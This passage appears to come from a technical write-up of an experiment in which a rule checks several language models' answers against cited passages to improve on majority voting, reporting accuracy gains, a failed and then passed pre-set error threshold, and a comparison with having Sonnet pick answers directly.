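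On 1,000 questions, this raised accuracy from 77.1% for a majority vote to 85.0%. On the 526 questions where the models gave a mix of right and wrong answers, the rule corrected 91 wrong results and made 12 right ones wrong. Some of the gain came from breaking ties in a fixed way instead of at random. When Grainulation removed the cited text or replaced it with unrelated text, 76 of the 91 corrections disappeared, so most of them depended on the cited text.

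The rule nevertheless failed a safety test that Grainulation had set in advance, which allowed it to overturn at most 5% of the vote's correct answers. It overturned 12 of 376, or 3.2%, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 5.5%. The check can go wrong when a source supports a false answer. For example, a passage that calls Sydney the capital of Australia supports the answer "Sydney", although the capital is Canberra.

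Grainulation then changed the rule to keep the most common answer whenever a source supported it. With five different models on the same questions, the new rule corrected 73 errors and introduced three. It passed, overturning 0.75% of the vote's correct answers, with an upper limit of 2.2%. The questions had already influenced the rule's design, so the rule still needs a test on new ones.

Asking Sonnet to choose an answer directly worked better than either rule. Given the same answers and passages, it was right on 93.9% of the first group's 526 mixed questions, compared with 86.5% for the original rule. It also cost 1.4 cents per question instead of 2.1. But a program can save and reuse the separate checks. Grainulation removed one model at a time from the 702 questions on which the models had disagreed and recalculated all 3,510 results in 23 seconds without another model call. The chosen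 answer changed in 9.4% of cases.
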